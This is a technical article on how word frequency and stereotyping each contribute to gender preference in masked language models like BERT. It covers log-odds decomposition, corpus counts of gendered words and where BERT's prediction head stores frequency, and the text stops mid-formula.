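# Word frequency and gender bias in masked language models: why masculine words score higher and how to separate this from stereotyping

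## Masked language models and two sources of gender preference

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict words hidden from a text, using the words on both sides of each gap. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018. Such models mostly work in the background, classifying documents and finding passages that match a search query. They were still in heavy use at the end of 2024, when *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) noted that retrieval models of this family made up over half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

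When the pronoun in an English sentence is hidden, a masked language model often gives *he* a higher probability than *she*. One explanation is that the training text links some activities with men and others with women, and the model has learned these stereotypes. Another is word frequency. If masculine words are more common in the training text, *he* is more likely to fill a blank whatever the sentence is about. *Unmasking the Mask* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) raised this possibility as a criticism of an existing bias test. A single comparison of *he* with *she* mixes the two influences, and a short piece of probability theory shows how to separate them.

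### How the model learns to fill a blank

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the original BERT model on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The model receives text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Common words such as *he* and *she* are single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces, sometimes oddly. Kaneko and Bollegala give the example of *hispanic* splitting into *his* and *panic*.

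During training, a program picks 15% of the token positions in each sequence at random. It replaces 80% of the tokens at these positions with a mask marker, replaces 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask all of them because the marker never appears in the ordinary text that people later give the model. For each chosen position, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The loss at each chosen position is minus the logarithm of the probability of the original token, and the program adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss.

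This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain blank occurs 100 times, that *he* fills it 75 times and *she* 25 times, and that the surrounding words don't help predict which pronoun appears. A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives them 0.75 and 0.25 has an average loss of 0.56, the lowest of any split. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce an imbalance in the text even where no stereotype is involved.

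Nobody can measure exactly how close models trained on natural text come to that optimum, because the true probabilities are unknown. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, avoided this problem by generating 7.5 million sentences from a large grammar whose probabilities they knew and training three small masked models on them. The models' log-probabilities accounted for about 93% of the variation in the true ones. In the model they followed through training, the probabilities of pronouns were close to the true values almost from the start. Artificial sentences lack much of what real ones contain, so the 93% figure cannot be applied to BERT, but it does suggest that the training method produces roughly the probabilities that minimize the loss.

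Recent models have moved away from the 15% masking rate. Warner and colleagues hid 30% of tokens when they trained ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, because earlier work had found 15% sub-optimal. The Icelandic models in *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) also start training at 30%, then drop to 15% for the last phase. Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks over many passes, are trained in much the same way but with a randomly varying rate, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains. All of these models still assign each token a probability of filling a blank, given the visible tokens, so the arithmetic below applies to them too.

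### Log-odds and sentence scores

The standard way to compare two words in one blank is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the masculine word divided by that of its feminine counterpart:

log-odds = log ( P(he | context) / P(she | context) )

Here "context" means the visible words, and the vertical bar means "given". Zero means the two words are equally likely, and a positive value means the masculine word is more likely. Some papers put *she* on top, which flips the sign. Because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, the sum cancels and the log-odds equals the model's raw score for *he* minus its raw score for *she*. The log-odds therefore does not depend on the scores of other candidate words. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give the same log-odds as 0.006 and 0.002, although in the second case the model puts nearly all its probability on other words.

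Some bias tests score whole sentences instead. A left-to-right language model can do this exactly: it multiplies the probability of each word given the words before it, and the product is the probability of the sentence. A masked model offers no such product. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), which hides each token in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens:

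PLL(sentence) = sum over all positions t of log P(token t | all the other tokens)

Scoring a sentence of ten tokens takes ten copies, each with a different token hidden. The resulting score is useful for ranking sentences, but it is not the log-probability of the sentence, because each prediction uses words that the score also counts elsewhere. For example, given either half of the name *Burkina Faso*, a good model is almost certain of the other, so the two halves barely lower the score, however rare the name is in the training text.

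The same thing happens inside a word that the vocabulary splits into pieces. In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed that PLL inflates the scores of such words, and proposed hiding the later pieces of the word along with the piece being scored. The problem does not affect the pair *he* and *she*, but it may affect comparisons between a rare feminine job title and a common masculine one.

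### Splitting the odds with Bayes' rule

The probability that *he* and a given context occur together has two equivalent forms:

P(he, context) = P(he | context) × P(context) = P(context | he) × P(he)

The same holds for *she*. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(context), and what remains is Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

P(he | context) / P(she | context) = ( P(he) / P(she) ) × ( P(context | he) / P(context | she) )

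The left side is the model's odds for the blank. The factor P(he)/P(she) compares the base rates of the two words, meaning how likely each is without any informative context. The factor P(context | he)/P(context | she) is the association between context and gender, meaning how much more likely these surrounding words are around a *he* than around a *she*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds equal a base-rate term plus an association term.

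The association term has a familiar form in the study of word statistics. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies predict, on a log scale:

PMI(he, context) = log ( P(he, context) / ( P(he) × P(context) ) ) = log ( P(context | he) / P(context) )

Subtract the same expression for *she*, and P(context) cancels again:

PMI(he, context) − PMI(she, context) = log ( P(context | he) / P(context | she) )

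Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, derived this identity for word counts and applied it to a 2014 copy of English Wikipedia. They counted the words that appeared near a set of female words, such as *she*, *woman* and *daughter*, and near a matching male set. *Nurse* was 3.73 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one. The male-to-female ratio is therefore 0.27, and its logarithm is −1.32.

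Such a ratio is a rate per gendered word, so doubling the number of male words in the corpus, in the same contexts as before, would not change it. Frequency does affect how precisely it can be estimated, though. Valentini and colleagues give an approximate standard error, the square root of 1/m + 1/f, where m and f are the numbers of times the context word appears near male and near female words. The rarer gender contributes most of this error. If the counts were 100 and 10, for example, the error would be about 0.33, nearly all of it due to the count of 10.

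PMI is also symmetric. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) write in *Surface Form Competition* that the log of P(y | x)/P(y) equals the log of P(x | y)/P(x). This is useful because a masked model gives P(he | context) directly, whereas the probability of a whole context given *he* is hard to extract. Dividing P(he | context) by the base rate of *he*, and doing the same for *she*, recovers the association without computing P(context | he).

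All of this is exact for counts taken from one corpus. *CONTESTS* (2024) points out that conditional probabilities computed from the same counts cannot contradict one another. A trained network's predictions can, because it makes a separate prediction for every pattern of blanks and, as *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) observes, never defines an explicit joint distribution over text from which they would all follow. For example, two-word sentences over a two-word vocabulary have four possible forms. Their probabilities must sum to one, so three numbers determine the whole distribution. Hiding one word at a time requires four predictions, and a network can set all four independently, so they may not fit any single distribution.

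Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, measured how much the predictions of RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, conflict with each other. They collected 7,431 sets of word pairs that could fill the same place in a sentence, such as *brown cats*, *brown dogs*, *white cats* and *white dogs*. For each set, they computed one of the model's predictions from the other seven and compared it with the model's actual output. The two differed by about 0.8 in log-probability on average, which makes one more than twice the other. Correcting the probabilities of *he* and *she* beside *nurse* may therefore give a different association from hiding *nurse* and reading off its probability after each pronoun. The words in each pair were adjacent and did not test gender, so the size of the discrepancy for pronouns is unknown, but a discrepancy this large matters when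 the differences being measured are small.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, *he* is three times as common as *she*, and each of three sentences has only one informative word: *nurse*, *arrived* or *engineer*. The *nurse* context is one sixth as likely around *he* as around *she*, the *arrived* context is equally likely around both, and the *engineer* context is twice as likely around *he*.

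| Informative word | Association (he : she) | Odds with a base ratio of 3 | Odds if only the base rates become equal | Odds if only the associations become equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1/6 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 3 |
| arrived | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| engineer | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Under the original odds, *he* gets 33% of the two pronouns' combined probability in the sentence with *nurse*, 75% in the one with *arrived* and 86% in the one with *engineer*. The corresponding log-odds (natural logarithms) are −0.69, 1.10 and 1.79. The sentence with *arrived* carries no stereotype, so its odds of 3 come entirely from the base rate.

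Equalising the base rates lowers every log-odds by 1.10, which makes *arrived* neutral. The stereotyping is unchanged, because the odds for *nurse* and *engineer* still differ by a factor of 12, a difference of 2.48 in log-odds.

Equalising the associations has the opposite effect. The contrast disappears, and every sentence favours *he* by 3 to 1, including the one about the nurse, which previously favoured *she*. Counting the sentences where *he* wins would make the model look more biased, because the count rises from two to three even though the model has no stereotypes left.

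The sign of a single log-odds can also mislead. If a sentence about a librarian has an association of 1/2, the odds are 1.5, so the model favours *he* even though the text links *librarian* with women.

### What one can observe, and what needs a cause

The masculine default is a model's average preference for masculine over feminine words across contexts, whatever its cause. Computing it requires only a model and a list of sentences. In the example, it is 0.73, the mean of the three original log-odds.

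Frequency-driven bias is the part of the masculine default caused by masculine words being more common in the training text. If the model had trained on text with the same associations but equal numbers of masculine and feminine words, the default would have been smaller by this amount. An average over sentences cannot by itself show how much of the default is due to frequency, because the same average could also arise if the sentences lean towards male-associated topics or if the language uses masculine forms for people in general.

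Stereotype-driven bias is the change in a model's gender preference when the context changes from one stereotyped as female to one stereotyped as male. In the example, it is the difference of 2.48 between the log-odds in the *nurse* and *engineer* sentences. Taking the difference cancels the base-rate term, provided that the sentences are otherwise alike.

*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) also separates baseline gender preference from stereotyping, but in left-to-right models. It measures the log-odds of the stereotyped pronoun after a sentence containing a gender-stereotyped concept, such as a cosmetics store, and subtracts the log-odds after a neutral control sentence. Averaged over four models, the difference was 0.81 when the person in the sentence engaged with the concept, which multiplies the odds by 2.2, and 0.66 when the person only walked past. In sampled answers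 from nine models, walking past a female-associated concept raised the share of female answers from 14.2% under the control to 34.8%. The rise of about 20 points is the effect of the stereotype. The low share under the control may reflect a masculine default, though the remaining answers included neutral ones as well as male ones.

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) uses "prior bias" to mean the split between masculine and feminine forms when the source sentence gives no clue to gender. Two of the models tested, Llama2 and TowerBase, chose the masculine about 85% of the time. *EuroGEST* (2025), a multilingual test of gender stereotypes, likewise reports how often a model chooses the masculine separately from how closely its choices follow stereotypes.

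In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and examined its internal representations of job titles, not the probabilities it assigned to masked words. The representations matched the gender stated in the sentence far more often when the pairing was stereotypical. Generic job titles were also represented as male, even after the pronoun for *she*. The model therefore showed both stereotyping and a male default. But the generic Dutch titles are historically the masculine forms, so the male default could come from grammar instead of raw word frequency, and its cause needs separate proof.

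### Which base rate, and which zero

A base rate belongs to a grammatical slot as well as to a corpus. English *her* does two jobs, as in *her book* and *saw her*, where the masculine has *his* and *him*. A corpus count of *his* against *her* therefore matches the base ratio in neither slot. Bayes' rule still works if every probability in it is conditional on the slot:

P(he | slot, word) / P(she | slot, word) = ( P(he | slot) / P(she | slot) ) × ( P(word | he, slot) / P(word | she, slot) )

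Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, estimated the slot's base rate from BERT itself. They hid both the pronoun and the job in sentences like *he is a programmer*, leaving only the sentence structure as evidence. Prior correction divides a word's probability in a context by its probability in the same sentence with the informative word hidden. Holtzman and colleagues took a similar approach with left-to-right models. They found that estimates of an answer's probability without context "vary wildly", so they measured the baseline probability after a short string typical of the task, such as *because*.

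BERT is partly prepared for a sentence with two blanks. Its training hides several positions at once, and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that it therefore learns to predict tokens whose neighbours are also unknown. But two blanks in a four-word sentence are a much higher proportion than the 15% hidden in training, so the estimate deserves some caution.

The zero point of association also depends on the choice of contexts. Over a whole corpus, the ratio P(context | he)/P(context | she) averages exactly 1 when each context is weighted by how often it occurs with *she*. A test uses only a few dozen or a few thousand contexts, and these need not balance. In the worked example, the average log-odds is −0.37 even with equal base rates, because *nurse* leans further towards *she* than *engineer* leans towards *he*. Replacing *nurse* with *librarian*, whose association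 is 1/2, brings the average to zero without any change to the model.

Researchers who want neutral contexts therefore have to choose a cutoff for what counts as neutral. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) drew their seed words from about 21,700 words whose PMI with *she* differed from their PMI with *he* by no more than 0.263. Within that range, *dormitory* and *baths* leaned female, while *decision* and *motivational* leaned male. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with their controls, where concepts they had chosen as gender-neutral still moved the log-odds slightly towards the female pronoun.

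## How often masculine and feminine words occur in training text

The frequency explanation holds only if masculine words are more common in the training text. Kaneko and Bollegala checked this on 3 billion tokens from BookCorpus (a large collection of books) and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. BERT was trained on the same two sources.

### Eight gender words in BERT's training text

Kaneko and Bollegala took their words from CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired test sentences about nine types of social bias. For each type, they ranked eight frequent words, four for a historically advantaged group and four for a disadvantaged one. The gender words, from most to least common, were *he, his, her, she, men, woman, him, women*. The mean rank is 3.75 for the masculine words and 5.25 for the feminine words.

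A gap of this size could easily be chance. There are 70 ways to give four of the eight ranks to the masculine words, and in 17 of them the ranks add up to 15 or less, as they do here. The one-sided p-value is therefore 17/70, or about 0.24. The raw counts in the paper's appendix put *him* in fifth place, ahead of *men*, which changes the means to 3.5 and 5.5 and the p-value to 12/70, or about 0.17. (The appendix gives two different counts for *woman*, but neither affects this result.)

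Kaneko and Bollegala write that words for advantaged groups are "statistically significantly" more frequent. Their data support this better for the nine bias types together than for gender alone. The advantaged group has the better mean frequency rank in all nine types. This would happen by chance less than once in 500 times if the types were independent, but they are not fully independent because a few words appear under more than one type.

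Ranks also ignore the size of the differences. *He* occurs 29.6 million times in this corpus and *she* 16.2 million times, a ratio of 1.83, and no significance test is needed to establish that *he* is more common here. The test addresses whether masculine words in general are more common, and eight words are too few to settle that. For the pronoun pair, the ratio gives a base-rate term of 0.60 in the log-odds.

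### Pronouns in other corpora

The imbalance is larger in most other collections. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) counted 5.3 million masculine pronouns and 1.6 million feminine ones in the One Billion Word Benchmark, the training text of the earlier language model ELMo. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) examined BookCorpus, Wikipedia and a sample of WebText, the web pages used to train GPT-2. For each gender, it counted the sentences that contain a pronoun of that gender, and how many of those also mention a stereotypically male or female job. The ratios below are calculated from its counts.

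| Corpus | Masculine : feminine, all sentences | With a stereotypically male job | With a stereotypically female job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| WebText sample | 3.1 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| BookCorpus | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The last two columns show the effects of both base rate and association in real text. In the One Billion Word corpus, the ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns falls from 5.3 for stereotypically male jobs to 2.2 for stereotypically female ones, so the text does contain the stereotype. Yet masculine pronouns remain the majority even in sentences that mention female jobs, in all four corpora. A model that reproduced these frequencies would favour *he* in such sentences overall. In Wikipedia, the ratio for female jobs equals the overall ratio, which means that these jobs, as a group, are no more associated with *she*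 than the rest of the text is. The counts are rough because a pronoun in the same sentence as a job title may refer to someone else.

BookCorpus strongly affects BERT's base rate. It supplied only about a quarter of BERT's training words, with Wikipedia supplying the rest, but by Tan and Celis's counts it contains nearly three quarters of the sentences with feminine pronouns. Together the two sources have 1.9 sentences with masculine pronouns for each one with feminine pronouns, while Wikipedia alone has 3.4. A masked model trained only on Wikipedia should therefore have a much stronger masculine base rate than BERT.

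Counts for newer corpora come mainly from research on left-to-right models. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model, found masculine pronouns in 50.7% of documents and feminine ones in 28.5%, a ratio of 1.8. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus used to train the open model OLMo. They retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned it. Feminine words outnumbered masculine ones for only 28 of the 220 occupations.

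English text does not always contain more masculine words than feminine ones. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, counted 2.41 million feminine and 2.24 million masculine words in the instruction data used to fine-tune OLMo 3, a feminine surplus of 7.7%. Most occupations in the same data were still predominantly male, so the gender with more words overall is not always the one linked to most occupations. The dataset, with about 2.1 million prompts and responses, is much smaller than a pretraining corpus, and the count does not show which gender is more common in OLMo 3's pretraining text.

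### Why masculine pronouns are more common

Masculine words are more frequent partly because more texts are about men. Thaler and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, which means more than 4.5 biographies of men for each biography of a woman. This partly explains Wikipedia's masculine-to-feminine pronoun ratio of 3.4. Employment does not fully account for the imbalance, because women's share of most occupations was lower in the Dolma sample than in US labour statistics. Tan and Celis suggest that BookCorpus is closer to parity because fiction tends to represent the genders more equally.

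A second reason is the generic masculine, the use of masculine words for people of any or unknown gender. *Transcending the "Male Code"* (Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre, 2023) describes how speakers treat masculine words as neutral and tend to assume that a person is a man when nothing indicates their gender. Both habits add masculine words to a text even when it isn't about a particular man.

The two reasons are hard to separate with pronouns alone, but names help because a name refers to a particular person. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) reports on 10,019 news texts from 2023, of which 8,081 used the generic masculine. Mentions by name numbered 36,047 for men and 22,544 for women, a ratio of 1.6, while mentions by pronoun numbered 19,997 for men and 13,051 for women, a ratio of 1.5. If generic pronouns were the main source of the imbalance, the ratio should have been higher for pronouns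 than for names. In these texts, the larger cause seems to be that journalists wrote more about men.

A generic *he* raises a model's base rate for *he* as much as one that refers to a man. But generic uses also cluster in particular contexts, where they can look like stereotypes. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) found that phrases containing *do* had a very strong masculine lean in ukWaC, a corpus of web pages, and attributed this to the use of *he* for people in general. A model could learn to associate *he* with these phrases without associating men with the activities they describe.

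The imbalance can still be harmful even if word frequency explains it. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) calls the difference in counts "a type of bias in itself", separate from the stereotyped contexts in which men and women appear. A text that rarely mentions women under-represents them even if it describes both genders in the same way.

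### Pairs where the feminine word is more common

Masculine pronouns are more common than feminine ones, but the same is not true of every pair of gendered words. The table combines word counts from three sources. Kaneko and Bollegala used Wikipedia and BookCorpus, Valentini and colleagues used a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, and *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) used a 200-million-token sample of OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages.

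| Pair | Corpus | Masculine | Feminine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he / she | Wikipedia + BookCorpus | 29,565,671 | 16,184,610 | 1.83 |
| husband / wife | Wikipedia + BookCorpus | 310,454 | 558,139 | 0.56 |
| he / she | Wikipedia | 11,815,189 | 3,517,570 | 3.36 |
| his + him / her + hers | Wikipedia | 11,414,670 | 3,726,114 | 3.06 |
| man / woman | Wikipedia | 443,881 | 236,954 | 1.87 |
| son / daughter | Wikipedia | 541,828 | 294,043 | 1.84 |
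| brother / sister | Wikipedia | 287,544 | 179,511 | 1.60 |
| boy / girl | Wikipedia | 124,326 | 141,616 | 0.88 |
| male / female | Wikipedia | 181,471 | 282,159 | 0.64 |
| boyfriend / girlfriend | OpenWebText2 sample | 5,333 | 7,442 | 0.72 |

The masculine word is more common in five of the seven Wikipedia pairs. If either direction were equally likely for each pair, the masculine word would be more common in five or more pairs 23% of the time, so these pairs don't establish a general rule either. Pronouns make up 92% of the Wikipedia occurrences in the table, so they largely determine the overall ratio. Masculine pronouns are 3.2 times as common as feminine ones, while the other masculine words together are only 1.4 times as common as their feminine counterparts. An evaluation that compares *man* with *woman* therefore needs a different base rate from one that compares *he* with *she*.

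Some of the exceptions may have the same cause as the masculine surplus. A text about a man is likely to call his partner his *wife* or *girlfriend*, and writers may add *female* where readers would otherwise assume a man. *Llama 2* offers a similar explanation for its own data. Among documents with a word for gender or sex, 50.0% contained *female* and 39.1% contained *male*, although masculine pronouns were far more widespread than feminine ones. Pairs such as *wife* and *husband* can help test the frequency explanation, because frequency alone should make a model favour *wife*.

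### Problems of counting

Ratios from different studies are often not comparable, because the studies count different things. *Llama 2* counts documents, so a document with fifty uses of *he* and one of *she* adds one to each total. This hides much of the difference in word frequency and may help explain why its ratio of 1.8 is lower than the 3.3 that Zhao and colleagues' counts give for the One Billion Word corpus. Token counts suit masked models best, because a word that occurs twice as often becomes a training target about twice as often.

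*Her* corresponds to both *his* and *him*, which distorts comparisons between single forms. In Kaneko and Bollegala's corpus, *his* is 1.2 times as common as *her*, and *him* is less than half as common, so comparing only *him* with *her* would suggest that feminine pronouns dominate. Together, *his* and *him* are 1.65 times as common as *her*, much closer to the ratio of 1.83 for *he* to *she*. The rank test has the same problem because it counts *his* and *him* separately, which puts *him* below *her*. Finding the base rate for one role, such as the possessive in *her book*, requires a program that labels the grammatical role of each *her*.

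Word counts can also be wrong if they miss capitalized forms. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on another subject, took word counts for two large corpora from infini-gram, a searchable index of training text. The index is case-sensitive, so a count of *he* has to include *He* at the start of sentences. The paper also notes that the indexed version of Dolma only approximates OLMo 2's training mixture. Any base rate is similarly approximate if it comes from a public corpus that resembles a model's training data but isn't identical to it.

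Some gendered words also have meanings unrelated to a person's gender. Gadhia and colleagues note that their lists include *miss*, also a verb, and *pop*, also a kind of music, so their totals are upper bounds on gendered use. *Male* and *female* can also describe animals and plants. In other languages, the pronouns themselves can be ambiguous. German *sie* means both "she" and "they", and capitalized it is also the polite "you", whereas *er* means only "he" or, for masculine nouns, "it". Simply comparing counts of *er* and *sie* therefore overstates how often German text refers to women, and could show more feminine than masculine pronouns in a corpus that is mostly about men.

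## How word frequency enters a model's predictions

In BERT's training text, *he* is 1.83 times as common as *she*. A masked model learns this ratio because reproducing it lowers the training loss. Researchers have studied how this happens by tracking predictions during training and examining the final steps that turn a model's internal state into word probabilities.

### Frequency comes first in training

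For a model that cannot use the context at all, the lowest loss comes from giving each word its corpus frequency at every blank. This set of probabilities is the unigram distribution. Any other set p raises the average loss by

Σ f(w) log ( f(w) / p(w) )

where f(w) is the share of word w in the training text. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

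Neural models learn to predict the unigram distribution early in training. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, trained translation models and found that after a few hundred updates the output closely matched this distribution, whatever the context. These models produce text from left to right, but Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found the same stage in a masked model, a BERT they trained from scratch on BookCorpus and a set of Wikipedia articles. Its predictions first approached the unigram distribution, then the frequencies of words given their immediate neighbours, and finally moved away from both as the model learned to use more of the sentence. Of the 611 words they tracked, *he*, *she*, *his* and *her* were among the first the model learned.

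Learning word frequencies can temporarily make some predictions worse. Chang and Bergen trained an LSTM, an older type of network, for comparison. Its predicted probability for *lollipop* moved towards the word's very low corpus frequency, although a random guess would have given a smaller loss on that word.

After the early stage ends, the base rate still affects the odds at every blank, by Bayes' rule. Meister and colleagues also tried to suppress the early stage by penalising models for resembling the unigram distribution at the start of training. These models were no better than ordinary ones, and some were worse.

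### BERT's prediction head

The prediction head is the last block of BERT. It takes a vector x, the model's internal description of a masked position (768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models), and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, give its equations, which amount to four steps:

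x′ = GELU( x W_FC + b_FC )

h = γ ⊙ ( x′ − mean(x′) ) / sd(x′)

score(i) = ( h + b_LN ) · w_i + b_last(i)

P(i | context) = exp(score(i)) / Σ_j exp(score(j))

The head first multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds the vector b_FC and applies GELU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Layer normalization then rescales the numbers to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and multiplies each by its own learned factor from γ.

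In the third step, the head adds the vector b_LN and takes the dot product with w_i, the vector that represents token i. For vectors of a given length, the dot product is largest when they point in the same direction. The head also adds b_last(i), a single number for each token. The last step is the softmax.

The terms b_FC, b_LN and b_last are "biases" only in the technical sense of learned constants. The vector h changes from sentence to sentence, but b_LN and b_last are fixed after training. This makes them a natural place to store word frequencies, which also do not depend on the sentence.

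Models do not seem to store word frequency in b_last on their own, although this final bias has one entry per token and could hold the logarithm of each token's frequency. In Meister and colleagues' translation models, it hardly moved from its starting value, so the information about frequency had to be elsewhere. When Meister and colleagues set the bias to the log-frequencies before training, it accounted for the effect of frequency, and the rest of the network without the bias no longer gave more common words higher probabilities.

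### Removing the constants one at a time

Kobayashi and colleagues looked for where BERT stores frequency by feeding it 5,000 passages of web text with some tokens masked and averaging its predictions for the masked tokens. They calculated the KL divergence between this average and the word frequencies in BERT's training text, then repeated this with each constant removed. They did the same for GPT-2, a left-to-right model whose head has neither b_FC nor b_last.

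| Model | Original | Without b_LN | Without b_FC | Without b_last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| BERT-large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | – | – |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | – | – |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | – | – |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.14 | 0.17 | – | – |

Removing b_LN nearly doubled the divergence in both BERT models, because common words became less likely and rare words more likely. Removing the other two constants had much smaller effects. In GPT-2, the effect of removing b_LN fell from 0.69 in the smallest model to 0.03 in the two largest. With nothing removed, all four GPT-2 models match corpus frequencies equally well, so the larger ones must store most of their word frequency information elsewhere.

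These figures show where the model stores frequency information, but they do not measure how strongly frequency influences any one prediction. A word's probabilities across all contexts average to its overall frequency, so any accurate model's average prediction is close to the corpus frequencies, wherever the model stores them.

In BERT-base, the dot product of b_LN with a token's vector also tends to be larger for more frequent tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The vector h is nearly perpendicular to b_LN, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.08 (zero is a right angle and one is the same or opposite direction). Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the prediction head introduces the frequency effect, which is absent from the states before it.

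That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.03, so 0.08 is more alignment than chance would produce. Cosine also ignores length, so a long h could still add or subtract a fair amount along b_LN.

Fine-tuning changes what b_LN encodes. Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers. The correlation between the dot products and word frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with frequencies in the original training text fell only from 0.78 to 0.73. If BERT behaves the same way, fine-tuning it on text with a different ratio of *he* to *she* could change its masculine default.

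### What the constants add to the log-odds

Because the log-odds is the difference between the two pronouns' scores, the equations above give

log-odds = h · (w_he − w_she) + b_LN · (w_he − w_she) + b_last(he) − b_last(she)

Only the first term depends on the sentence. The vector b_LN adds the same amount, b_LN · (w_he − w_she), to the log-odds in every context. If this number is positive, it raises the log-odds of *he* over *she* as much in a sentence about a nurse as in one about an engineer.

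The constant therefore contributes to the masculine default but not to stereotype-driven bias, which is a difference between contexts. Prior correction also cancels the constant, because its value is the same when the informative word is hidden.

The masculine default over a set of sentences has a similar form:

masculine default = mean(h) · (w_he − w_she) + b_LN · (w_he − w_she) + b_last(he) − b_last(she)

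The average of h is not necessarily zero, so the b_LN term may be larger or smaller than the whole default, or have the opposite sign.

Neither Kobayashi and colleagues nor Meister and colleagues measured this term for gendered words, and the results for the whole vocabulary don't show its effect on those words. *He* and *she* make up about 1.5% of the tokens in BERT's training text, by Kaneko and Bollegala's counts. If a model that matched the corpus perfectly were changed to treat the two as equally common, its KL divergence would rise by less than 0.001. The measured rise of 0.19 in BERT-base could therefore occur whether b_LN favours *he*, *she* or neither. The correlation of 0.84 doesn't show which it favours either, because it describes a trend from the rarest tokens to the most common, and both pronouns are among the most common.

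### A measurement for gendered words

The missing number is easy to compute from BERT's published weights, which include b_LN, w_he and w_she, and requires no test sentences. If b_LN accounted for the whole base rate, the result would be close to the natural logarithm of 1.83, or 0.60. Kobayashi and colleagues used a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, so *he* and *He* are separate tokens and need separate counts.

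A positive value for one pair of words would not show that frequency is the cause, because some other difference between the two vectors could also produce it. A better test would compare b_LN's contribution to many gendered pairs with the logarithm of each pair's frequency ratio. *Wife* is more common than *husband*, so the frequency explanation predicts a negative value for that pair, about −0.59 if b_LN reflects the full ratio. A general preference for masculine words would instead make the values for both pairs positive.

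The test also needs pairs of ungendered words with similar frequency ratios, to measure how much b_LN normally adds for a given ratio. If b_LN added more than this for masculine words, their frequency alone would not explain the difference. The same comparison should include b_last and the average of h · (w_he − w_she) over sentences with little information about gender, because BERT may divide the base rate among all three.

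Even a close match would be only a correlation across word pairs in one trained model. Showing that the counts cause the default requires changing the training text.

Deleting b_LN would be a poor way to remove the masculine default because it changes the probability of every word. When Kobayashi and colleagues deleted it, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 small, but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 xl. Evaluators can instead leave the model intact and subtract b_LN · (w_he − w_she) from the log-odds.

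### Newer models store frequency differently

Some newer encoders (models that, like BERT, read text in both directions) lack b_LN. Warner and colleagues removed the biases from every normalization layer of ModernBERT and from every linear layer except the last. *m3BERT* (2026), a multilingual encoder, replaces layer normalization with a variant whose standard form has no bias vector. Kobayashi and colleagues' results for BERT therefore don't carry over directly to these models.

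A model without b_LN can still store frequency, because the average of its internal states can do the same work. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, derived an approximate formula for this:

−log( average probability of token i ) ≈ A · w_i + B

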